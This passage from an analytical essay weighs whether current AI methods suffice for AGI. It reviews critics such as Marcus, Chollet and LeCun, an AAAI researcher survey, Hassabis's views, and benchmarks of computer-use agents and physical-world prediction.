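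Such a system still depends on the statements it receives. If the network misreads an email, the program will draw a valid conclusion from a false premise. Someone also has to supply the rules or find a way for the system to learn them, and much of what people know, such as how to tell whether an email sounds annoyed, is hard to put into rules. Neurosymbolic methods have therefore worked best in areas that already have precise rules, such as geometry. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a language model suggests new points and lines for a geometry problem, and a symbolic engine derives what follows from them.

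In 2025, Marcus argued that reasoning models which write and run code are already partly neurosymbolic, because the computer executes the code exactly. His favourable reaction to GPT-6 Astra continued this argument. The argument describes these systems reasonably well, but it makes his view harder to distinguish from the one he opposes. If a transformer that calls a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, then developers found what he said was missing while scaling known methods, without a paradigm shift. His position remains distinct if he means that a system needs symbols in its own architecture, with rules and knowledge that people partly supply.

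### Chollet: intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's argument concerns measurement. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. A chess program plays superbly and can't do anything else. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights and averages, his formula for a task amounts to:

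intelligence = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty measures how far the task goes beyond the situations the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, and both start with 10 units of priors. If the first needs 90 units of experience and the second needs 990, the first scores ten times as high.

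By this measure, a model's exam results mean little until we know how much of the material was in its training data. Amodei's suggestion that pretraining replaces part of evolution would move some training from experience to priors, but the score would stay the same because both are in the denominator. What people inherit from evolution lowers their scores too, and nobody knows how to measure it in the same units as a model's training. Chollet's exact definition uses the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, which no general procedure can calculate. ARC-AGI is his practical substitute. The original test gives a solver a few examples of each puzzle and requires only basic concepts that young children have, such as objects and counting.

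Chollet's remedy is program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that turns each example's input into its output. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10 billion five-step programs. If a neural network can narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only 3,125 remain. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop program synthesis guided by deep learning.

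If a company can collect enough data to train a model for every job, inefficient learning makes AGI expensive but doesn't rule it out. Chollet's argument about efficiency therefore has force to the extent that workers keep facing problems for which nobody has collected data, which depends partly on the job.

Chollet made his main concession in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did far better on his first test than earlier models had. He called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but not AGI, because it still failed some very easy ones. He also guessed that the model was searching through possible chains of reasoning, much as a program synthesizer searches through programs. If he was right, OpenAI had used known methods to build a different version of his remedy.

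### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. His work on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, did much to persuade researchers of the value of scale. Transformer quotes him as calling 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said computers are now so large that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

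Ilya Sutskever's main complaint when he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 was that models generalize much worse than people do. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever said developers train models like the first student, but even more narrowly, which could explain why models do so well on tests and then make strange mistakes in practical use.

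Shortly afterward he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. This puts him closer to Amodei than the phrase "age of research" suggests. He has not published what he thinks the missing idea is, so no one outside his company can judge whether it would be a standard breakthrough or a paradigm shift.

### Where the critics contradict one another

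The critics could all be right about what is missing, since a system could easily lack a world model, continual learning and explicit rules at once, but their proposed solutions are much harder to combine.

| | What designers build in | What the system mainly learns from |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | The modules and some basic drives | Observation, especially video and other sensor data |
| Sutton | General methods for learning and planning | Its own actions and their results |
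| Marcus | Symbols, rules and some knowledge | Data, combined with stored knowledge |
| Chollet | Basic concepts and a method of program search | A few examples of each new task |

The sharpest conflict is between Sutton and Marcus. Marcus wants designers to supply structure because he thinks learning from data alone doesn't reliably produce it. Sutton thinks supplying structure is the mistake he criticized in *The Bitter Lesson*. If Sutton is right, a company that follows Marcus will waste its effort, even if Marcus is right about the faults of language models.

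LeCun also disagrees with Marcus for a technical reason. Dawid and LeCun consider logic hard to combine with deep learning because a logical rule either applies or doesn't, so it doesn't indicate which small changes to a network's weights would reduce the error. This obstacle may not be permanent, since *Knowledge, Rules and Their Embeddings* (2026) proposes two ways to make a JEPA neurosymbolic.

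LeCun and Sutton disagree about where most learning should come from. Dawid and LeCun compare intelligence to a cake, in which reinforcement learning is only the cherry on top. Predicting hidden parts of a video can give a system millions of bits of information per example, while a reward gives it a few bits, and only some of the time. Sutton puts action and reward at the centre. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is closer to Sutton. It argues that an agent which only watches video can't learn how to act, because it sees what tends to happen together but can't test what causes what. But the two approaches can also complement each other. Transformer explains that an agent with a good world model could try out actions in simulation and would need less trial and error in the world.

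Because of these conflicts, the number of eminent critics is weaker evidence than it seems. Four people who think something is missing give us some reason to doubt the known-methods view, but they don't agree on an alternative. They also have financial interests, as Amodei and Brockman do. LeCun's company has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026), and Sutton, Chollet and Sutskever have companies too.

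### What a survey of researchers found

The AAAI report also contains the survey that critics cite most often. The panel of 24 researchers, which worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, invited the society's community to answer questions on the report's topics and received 475 responses. About 20% of respondents were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

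*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science described the question as being about scaling up large language models, but the wording covers all current approaches. That breadth makes the result more striking but also vaguer, because respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach and whether "scaling up" allowed for new training methods.

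The 76% figure probably doesn't represent the views of all 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (agents with physical bodies). The AAAI report warns that the embodied AI group was self-selected. People who chose to answer the questions about AGI may have had stronger views on it than those who skipped them.

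The answers on reasoning give Marcus some support. Of the respondents who took that topic, 61.8% (about 160 people) thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. But only 23.7% thought a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, so many of them evidently had something looser than formal logic in mind.

The survey also predates GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which was a clear improvement on GPT-4. Some respondents had told Live Science that benchmark scores had levelled off and that GPT-5 had never appeared. Its release removes one of the reasons they gave, but it doesn't show that the 76% were wrong, since a model can improve a great deal without reaching AGI.

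The result is also less clear evidence for a new approach than it seems from the headline figure. Someone who expected present methods to need one more advance like the first reasoning models could have answered that scaling up those methods was unlikely to be enough.

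## One or two breakthroughs within the present approach

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and was running Google DeepMind at the time of these interviews, takes roughly that position. In an April conversation with the start-up investor Y Combinator, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said he was pretty sure that pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback and chains of reasoning would be part of the final design for AGI. He said researchers still had to solve continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency. He put the odds at "about 50-50" between existing techniques scaling up to cover these with incremental innovation and one or two big ideas still being missing.

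In January Hassabis had leaned further towards the view that AGI needs new ideas. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, asked him whether the gaps were a limit of language models themselves. Hassabis said that, if pushed, he would guess AGI needs one or two more big innovations. He also rejected LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, saying the only question is whether large pretrained models will be the key component of AGI or the whole of it.

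### What Hassabis thinks is missing

Hassabis criticizes developers for handling memory by putting everything into the context window. He compares the window to a person's working memory, which holds about seven digits, while a model's holds a million tokens or more. But the window fills up with unimportant or wrong information, and finding the right item for a decision takes computation. Live video uses up a million tokens in about 20 minutes, so an eight-hour working day would take 24 million. The brain is more selective, replaying important episodes during sleep and integrating them with existing knowledge. DeepMind borrowed this idea for its 2013 Atari program, which trained repeatedly on stored episodes of its own play.

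Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean that a system shouldn't be brilliant at one task and fail at an easier one. His standard example, reported in Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), is a model that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but gets elementary maths wrong. He told Y Combinator that when he plays chess against Google's model Gemini and reads its reasoning, it sometimes considers a move, recognizes it as a blunder, finds nothing better, and plays it anyway. He thinks one or two tweaks may be enough to fix such faults.

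Hassabis also thinks compute is a bottleneck, and he called it the big one in *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), an episode of the investment podcast 20VC. Scaling still brought substantial returns, he said, though smaller ones than at the start. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A lab with twenty designs for a new kind of memory may have enough compute to test only five at a useful size. A shortage of compute can therefore delay a conceptual advance, and someone can consistently believe that AGI needs both more compute and new ideas.

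Hassabis probably has less at stake in this question than Amodei or LeCun, since Google DeepMind works on both scaling and new ideas. But his even odds are an informal judgement, and he doesn't say what counts as a "big idea" or why there should be no more than two. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he has since moved his predicted date for AGI earlier, partly because of progress with agents, systems that carry out multistep tasks on their own.

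### The gaps one by one

Khoja and Hiscott, whose article Hendrycks helped to draft, are more specific. They estimated the size of the advance needed for each ability on which GPT-5 lost points. The scores below are from October 2025.

| Gap | Evidence they gave | Advance they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8%, GPT-5 70.8% and people 88.9% | Business as usual |
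| Intuitive physics | On IntPhys 2, which asks whether a video is physically plausible, the best models did slightly better than chance | Business as usual |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text | Business as usual |
| Working memory | On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below people | Business as usual |
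| Hallucination (stating false things confidently) | GPT-5 gave invented answers to over 30% of the questions in SimpleQA; Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often | Business as usual |
| Hearing | A start-up's voice models outperformed those of the largest companies | Business as usual |
| Continual learning | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | One standard breakthrough |

Their case is strongest for hallucination and hearing, because in each area another developer had already done better with known methods. Claude had still not reached the human level in either. A model can also give fewer false answers by declining more questions, which makes it more trustworthy but doesn't improve its recall.

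Khoja and Hiscott rely on a trend for visual reasoning. GPT-5 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o, a model released 15 months earlier, and a straight line through the two scores would reach the human average about ten months later. But two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and the questions a model still gets wrong are likely to be the hardest. Intuitive physics has no trend to extend, because performance is still near chance. Khoja and Hiscott expect it to improve because general progress tends to raise many abilities at once. That has often happened, but the same argument would apply to almost any gap.

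They argue that the remaining problem with on-the-spot reasoning is mostly perception. Besides the IQ test, they cite an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse. This is good evidence that perception causes some of the failures. The text versions are less convincing, because whoever describes a picture in words has already decided which shapes and positions matter, and that can be a large part of solving the puzzle.

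They admit that continual learning is the most uncertain item, but they expect a standard breakthrough because the big companies are working hard on it and promising ideas are close to present methods. Amodei, for example, had suggested training a model specifically to learn from its context, and perhaps updating its weights as it went. Researchers therefore have something to try, but that is weak evidence about how large the step will be. In January 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that nobody had yet solved the problem.

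### Rising scores in computer use

Computer use, in which a model operates software through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, is a good test of whether a rising score means a closing gap. On OSWorld-Verified, the standard benchmark, GPT-5.2 completed 47.3% of tasks. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop* reported that GPT-5.4 reached 75% in March 2026, above the human score of 72.4%, so the gap appeared to have closed.

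However, the tasks were easy. According to Digitalic, the research organisation Epoch AI found that many needed fewer than ten steps. A model could do about 15% of them from a command line without using the graphical interface, and another 30% allowed shortcuts through Python scripts.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, replaced them with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as before. In one, an agent has to file an expenses claim by reading the policy, matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and finding an employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, fully completed 20.6% of the new tasks, although it earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. The researchers plotted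 some models' results by task length, and none of those models completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

The models could mostly click the right buttons and write working code. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. The models the researchers analysed spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing errors. These failures support Hassabis's list fairly directly, since the agents lacked memory, long-term reasoning and consistency. More inference compute didn't much help at least one model, GPT-5.5, which completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. More training might still help, and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, have come out since.

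Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports results from MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in Mac applications. The best system solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts but only 58.6% all four times, so it was inconsistent on more than a quarter of them. Its harness contained ready-made recipes for common chores. On tasks with no matching recipe, the harness gave no advantage over plain use of the screen, and most models did worse with it.

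### Tasks that nobody can rerun

In June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asked why computer use had improved so much more slowly than coding and mathematics. A program can usually check whether an agent has ordered the right item or submitted a form, so reinforcement learning ought to work well on such tasks. He suggested several reasons, including a shortage of good visual training data, but thought people underrated the need for tasks to be easy to repeat as well as easy to check. He called such tasks "grindable".

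Suppose a developer wants to train a model to add a feature to a piece of software. The developer can make a thousand identical copies of the software and let a thousand agents attempt the job at once. If 30 succeed, training can make the model more likely to do what those 30 did. However, the developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. A copy of the site would solve this, but building such copies has taken people a lot of work.

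Patel cares more about work that nobody could copy at all, such as building a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years, and no one can rerun a campaign with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. A person can still learn from a few such experiences. Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as a person, so they would need far more experience than exists.

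Patel considers it an open question whether RL generalizes well enough to cover such jobs, but he took one of Amodei's remarks as a bad sign. Amodei had said that a model may do worse with long inputs if its developers trained it on short ones. Patel reasoned that if skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it is hard to see how it would carry over from office exercises to founding a business. He conceded, probably rightly, that he might be reading too much into the remark. Handling longer inputs is a specific technical problem and may have little to do with whether judgement transfers.

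Later results show that models are no longer slow to improve at computer use, at least on shorter tasks. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks across six platforms. People averaged 68 steps and a little over three minutes per task. The table gives the human success rate and the best result by any model.

| Platform | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 95.8% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
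| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

On 12 tasks that combined a desktop and a phone, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall average of the models, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. Some errors would be serious in practice. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, and another made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another.

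The pattern across platforms fits Patel's explanation well. Models beat people on Linux and Android, which anyone can run in many copies, but trail them on Windows, which requires activation, and on the Mac and iPhone tasks, which require Apple hardware. Shen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though, and the models may instead have seen less training data from Apple's systems or struggled with iPhone controls such as picker wheels.

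The study's team built 18 applications, including imitations of a shop, a bank and a taxi service, and spent about 2,800 hours writing and checking the tasks, or more than nine hours per task. Patel expected AI systems to take over building such copies, and computer use to improve quickly once they did. Progress on these platforms is therefore consistent with his view. It suggests that the obstacle is temporary wherever someone can build a faithful copy, but it isn't evidence about his examples of elections and new companies.

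Results also depend on the scoring method. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. It isn't clear how much of the success on three-minute tasks will extend to work that takes hours.

### Objections from both sides

People who hold the known-methods view think Hassabis and Khoja concede too much. Patel presents their reply before arguing against it. They argue that poor sample efficiency in training hardly matters, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They care instead about how well a model learns within a session, and that has been improving. Amodei argued that longer context windows could help, and that one might eventually hold the equivalent of the six months' experience a new employee may need to become useful.

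How plausible this is depends on what the window has to hold. At Hassabis's rate for video, six months of eight-hour working days would take about 3 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times what a million-token window holds. Written notes would take far less space, but someone or something has to decide what to write down, and much of what an employee learns is hard to put into words. Patel adds that an ever-growing window is a poor substitute for learning, because people compress their experience, which helps them generalize. He also thinks it is wasteful that AI companies use 30–50% of their compute to serve customers without the models learning anything from the work.

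Those who want a new approach think the few-breakthroughs view underrates the missing piece. Sutton regards learning from experience as the basis of intelligence, so it is unlikely to be something that can be added to a finished model. Patel's point about sample efficiency lends this objection some support. Even a memory module that stored every experience permanently would be of little use to a model that needed thousands of examples to learn something. The single breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott expect would then have to make learning much more efficient as well as lasting, and could turn out to be a paradigm shift. LeCun would object more to their treatment of intuitive physics, where they expect ordinary engineering to develop an ability that models had barely begun to show.

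## Whether AI has a working grasp of the physical world

LeCun's claim that language models don't understand the physical world combines two questions. One is whether a model's words refer to anything, or have meaning only for the people who read them. The other is whether a system can predict physical events, such as whether a box near the edge of a table will fall. The answers can differ. A fuel gauge refers to the fuel in a tank, in a simple sense, but it can't predict anything. Most people wouldn't say a weather simulation knows what rain is, even though it can predict a storm. Experiments mostly test prediction, which matters more under any definition of AGI based on what a system can do.

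### Whether a model's words refer to anything

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition would lead to more symbols, never to an actual horse or river. Harnad concluded that a system's symbols can mean something to the system itself only if it can pick out some things through its senses. He didn't require this for every word, since someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. He was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by rules, and he thought neural networks might supply the link to the senses.

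The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies to one islander in the other's place. It can handle small talk and praise the islander's plan for a coconut catapult, because the islander supplies the meaning when reading its replies. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

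Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, and its replies were useless. Later models give sensible advice because they were trained on far more text about bears and sticks than two islanders would ever write. The argument was therefore a poor guide to what a system trained on text could say. It is harder to refute as an argument about meaning, because Bender and Koller can still say that the reader supplies the meaning, however good the advice is.

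Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière replied to this kind of argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They rely on a theory in which an internal state represents a thing if it carries information about the thing and some process selected it for doing so. A fuel gauge meets both conditions, because its needle moves with the fuel level and an engineer put it there for that reason. Text also carries information about the world, since people usually write that Paris is north of Marseille because it is. Training then strengthens the internal states that help a model get such things right. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the link between these states and the world is most explicit when developers train a model on human preferences, because people reward answers partly for being true. They argue that pretraining alone may be enough to create this link in limited domains.

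On this account, a system's words can refer to things even if it has no camera or body. People learn much of what they know from others, and most people who can talk sensibly about Neptune have never seen it. This is a reply to those who reject the theory because a model's link to the world always passes through human writers and raters. Even if Mollo and Millière are right, a model's word "table" could refer to tables even if the model contained little information about how tables behave.

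### What text and orbits can teach

In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a future "GPT-5000", would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed no text explained this. A year later, GPT-4 could easily answer questions of this kind, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

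A model could learn this fact even if LeCun was right that people rarely write it down. People write about cups on trays, luggage on trains and waiters who stumble, and a model trained to predict such text can pick up the general pattern. The model may also have been trained on discussions of LeCun's example, which became well known. In either case, the question only tests knowledge of what usually happens to objects on tables. Predicting what will happen to a particular object in a picture is much harder.

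Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether learning to predict accurately leads a model to the underlying physics. They trained a transformer of about 100 million parameters on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton explained such paths by a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

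G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model a little further to predict this force, then used a program to search for a simple formula that matched its predictions. The resulting formulas weren't Newton's law and made no physical sense. They also changed from one sample of solar systems to another, as if the model had learned many separate rules for continuing an orbit instead of one general law. Three large language models, including OpenAI's o3, also failed to recover Newton's law from examples, although it must have appeared many times in their training data.

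In an earlier, seemingly more encouraging experiment, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board, and could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. But Vafa and colleagues found that models of this kind tend to treat two different boards as alike if they allow the same next moves, having learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

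These results support critics who say neural networks learn patterns without learning causes. However, the orbit model was small, and nothing in its original training rewarded it for finding a force. Astronomers also predicted planets' positions for centuries before Newton. The experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without having found the law, but it can't rule out that more varied training would lead to it.

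### The Flip Test

A box on a table falls if its centre of mass is past the edge, so moving it a few millimetres can change the outcome while barely changing a picture of it. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such tipping points to test video world models, which take an image and generate a video of what happens next. It contains 300 pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes, across 25 tasks that include balls dropping into pipes, seesaws, rows of dominoes and rings thrown at posts. Half of the pairs came from a physics simulator. The other 150 pairs show realistic scenes, but only 59 of their 300 images came from footage of real events, and the rest are edited photographs or synthetic pictures.

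Each model received one image at a time and a prompt that listed the possible outcomes. The prompt for the simulated box also stated that the result depended on how far the box overhung the edge. Two AI judges watched each generated video and recorded the outcome, whether or not the video looked physically realistic. A model solved a pair only if both judges saw the correct outcome in both videos. Random guessing would solve 25% of pairs, because a guess is right half the time on each image.

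The best of the 11 models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of the pairs. It solved 31.3% of the realistic pairs but only 5.3% of the simulated ones, where no other model did better. Scores were low mainly because the models usually generated the same outcome for both images in a pair. Among pairs with clear videos, they did this 89% of the time in simulation and 72% of the time in realistic scenes. Generating the same outcome gets one image right and the other wrong, so it never solves the pair. Scoring below chance therefore means that the models mostly ignored the difference between the images, not that they would do worse than a coin flip on a single image.

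A model could also do well on pairs by changing its prediction whenever anything in the picture changed. To check for this, Luo and colleagues made groups of four simulated images separated by equal steps, with the tipping point between the second and third. The video models changed their predictions about as often on the harmless steps as on the decisive one, but Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model (one that takes in pictures and answers in text), changed its answer on 61% of the decisive steps and 15% of the others.

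Another test used 30 positions in each of 16 scenes, spread across both sides of the tipping point. The video models' predictions hardly changed across the range. Vision-language models responded to the position, but imprecisely. Gemini 4 Argon was right on only 38% of the images closest to the tipping point, and its accuracy passed 90% only eleven steps away.

To find out why the video models failed, the researchers stated the correct outcome in the prompt. The share of pairs that Gemini Omni Flash got right rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so it could usually draw the right event when told what should happen. The large improvement suggests that judging errors weren't the main cause of the low scores, although one of the judges agreed with human labels on only 79% of a sample of videos.

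Argon was much more accurate when it could write programs to measure distances in the image, getting only three of the 480 images around the tipping points wrong. On the realistic pairs, it solved 87.3% when it answered directly and 93.3% when it measured first. Letting it also run a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 answers, so the difficult part of these tasks was reading the scene.

These results support LeCun's view that learning to generate realistic video doesn't teach a model what decides an outcome. Two models designed for robotics were among the worst. Larger models scored only slightly higher than smaller ones. The biggest of Nvidia's Cosmos models scored 13.7%, compared with 10.7% for a smaller one. But Luo and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways, so their results are weaker evidence about scale than they would be if one design had been trained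 with increasing amounts of compute. They also didn't test a JEPA, LeCun's alternative, so we can't tell whether it would have done better.

People who hold the known-methods view can point out that the successful systems were vision-language models, which developers build with known methods and which LeCun considers a poor route to physical understanding. The ability to measure with code also supports their view, because it came from giving an existing model tools. However, measuring took about 11.5 minutes per image, which would be fast enough to check a drawing of a shelf but too slow to catch something falling off it. It also helped less when the important quantity was hard to see from one angle. Argon solved only 60% of pairs with stacks of books leaning on a prop.

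### Chain reactions

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can predict a longer series of events. Ferrara gave 30 models drawings in which a rolling ball sets off a chain of three to five mechanisms, such as pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes. Each mechanism might kill one of the people in the drawing, and the model had to work out who would die. Each of the 854 drawings has a twin in which a small difference in one measurement, such as the width of a pit, changes whether one person dies.

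The table shows how often four models were right about that person, how often they got everyone's fate right in both drawings, and their scores on the first measure when the prompt set out the deciding calculation.

| Model | Person whose fate changes | Both drawings fully right | Same person, with the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 16% | 85% |
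| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 39% | 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 40% | 81% |

A model that always gave the same answer for both drawings would score 50% in the first column and zero in the second. Misreading the picture explains little of the failure, because giving three Claude models the exact coordinates as text improved their unaided accuracy by at most 6 points. Pointing out which step mattered didn't help most of them much either. They improved a lot only when they were given the calculation. Some of that improvement came from extra information, because the calculation included quantities that a still picture doesn't show, such as the ball's speed.

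Luo and colleagues found that the difficult part was reading the scene, while Ferrara found that the difficult part was working out the consequences. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Whether a box falls off a table depends on a single comparison, but predicting the third event in a chain requires calculating how fast the ball is moving when it gets there. Ferrara also ran the Claude models without tools, so they had to do all the arithmetic in their written reasoning.

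GPT-6 Astra got both drawings right three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that known methods are still improving this ability. But Ferrara didn't test people, so it isn't clear how far the models are from human performance.

### Comparisons with people

People were nearly perfect on IntPhys 2, the test on which Khoja and Hiscott reported that models did slightly better than chance. Each scene has four clips, two physically possible and two impossible. In an impossible clip, an object might vanish while hidden or pass through something solid.

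Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, looked for knowledge of physics inside video models. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to judge from the model's internal activity whether a clip was physically possible. The probe got a scene right only if it scored both possible clips higher than both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six by chance.

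The best probe used VideoMAE, a model that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of a video, and got 73.9% of scenes right. The best probe for V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model built on LeCun's JEPA design, averaged 66.0%, but its results varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much. On a second test, which used pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, an older V-JEPA scored highest, at 95.0%. LTX-Video, a video generator, did worse than both kinds of model on both tests when they all used this type of probe.

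The models therefore contain more information about what is physically possible than the earlier scores suggested. VideoMAE's result also weakens the argument that a system can't learn about physics by predicting pixels. However, a probe is trained on labelled examples to extract this information, and the model itself might never use it when generating a video or planning an action.

V-JEPA 2 came much closer to people on Physion, a test in which viewers see about 1.5 seconds of a simulated scene and predict whether two objects will touch. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained probes for the task and compared them with about 100 people per clip. V-JEPA 2 was right 73.2% of the time and people 74.2%. But the model disagreed with the human majority on 26.4% of clips, while two random halves of the human group disagreed with each other on only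 4.8%.

This contrast is less striking than it looks. A majority vote of about 50 people cancels out many individual mistakes, so two such groups will usually agree. People were also wrong on about a quarter of the clips, so even a perfect predictor would often have disagreed with them. The model's scores on different types of scene are more informative. V-JEPA 2 beat people by 11.8 points on "linking" scenes, which depend largely on the shape and position of objects. It trailed them by 11.8 points on rolling and sliding and by 10.5 on dominoes, where it scored only 58.2%.

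Li and colleagues suggest that the model relies on regularities in what it can see, whereas people imagine what will happen next. That would explain why it struggles with dominoes, where the outcome depends on a chain of events after the clip ends. But their evidence is a correlation between errors and features of the scenes, and they tested only models with about 300 million parameters.

Models can also answer physics questions correctly by remembering how things normally behave. *InfiniteWorld* (Zhang, Cheng and Peng, 2026) makes memory less useful by changing gravity, friction, bounciness and other properties in simulated videos. If a ball falls upwards, a model that relies on memory will give the wrong explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 37% from the questions alone and 56% with frames from the videos added. Shuffling the frames lowered its score to 44%, so it was evidently using the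 order of events. But it still got many questions wrong, and a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, usually gave the answer that would be right on Earth.

Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *ChronoPhyBench* that leading commercial models often answered questions about real videos correctly without seeing the videos. High scores on familiar scenes are therefore weak evidence that a model can work out what is happening in an unfamiliar one.

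### Whether robots improve predictably

A robot acts on its predictions, so its errors are visible. Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video in 2025, while LeCun was still at the company. They then used less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to teach a version of it the effects of actions. In two laboratories that had supplied no training data, this version picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. The researchers helped it by supplying images of intermediate goals, such as the object already in the gripper.

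Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested whether models of this kind improve predictably with compute. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They then measured the error in each model's predictions of what the robot would see over the next nine steps. It followed this formula:

L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

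L is the error, C is the training compute, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. A, α and γ are constants estimated from the results. Because the exponent changes with compute, the curve can bend in a way that the simple scaling law for language models can't. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models.

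The same curve also shows diminishing returns from compute. On video from real robots, the fitted value of E is 0.218. With the published constants, the error is roughly 0.26 at 10²¹ operations, 0.23 at 10²² and 0.22 at 10²³. Another tenfold increase would reduce the error very little with the current data and training method.

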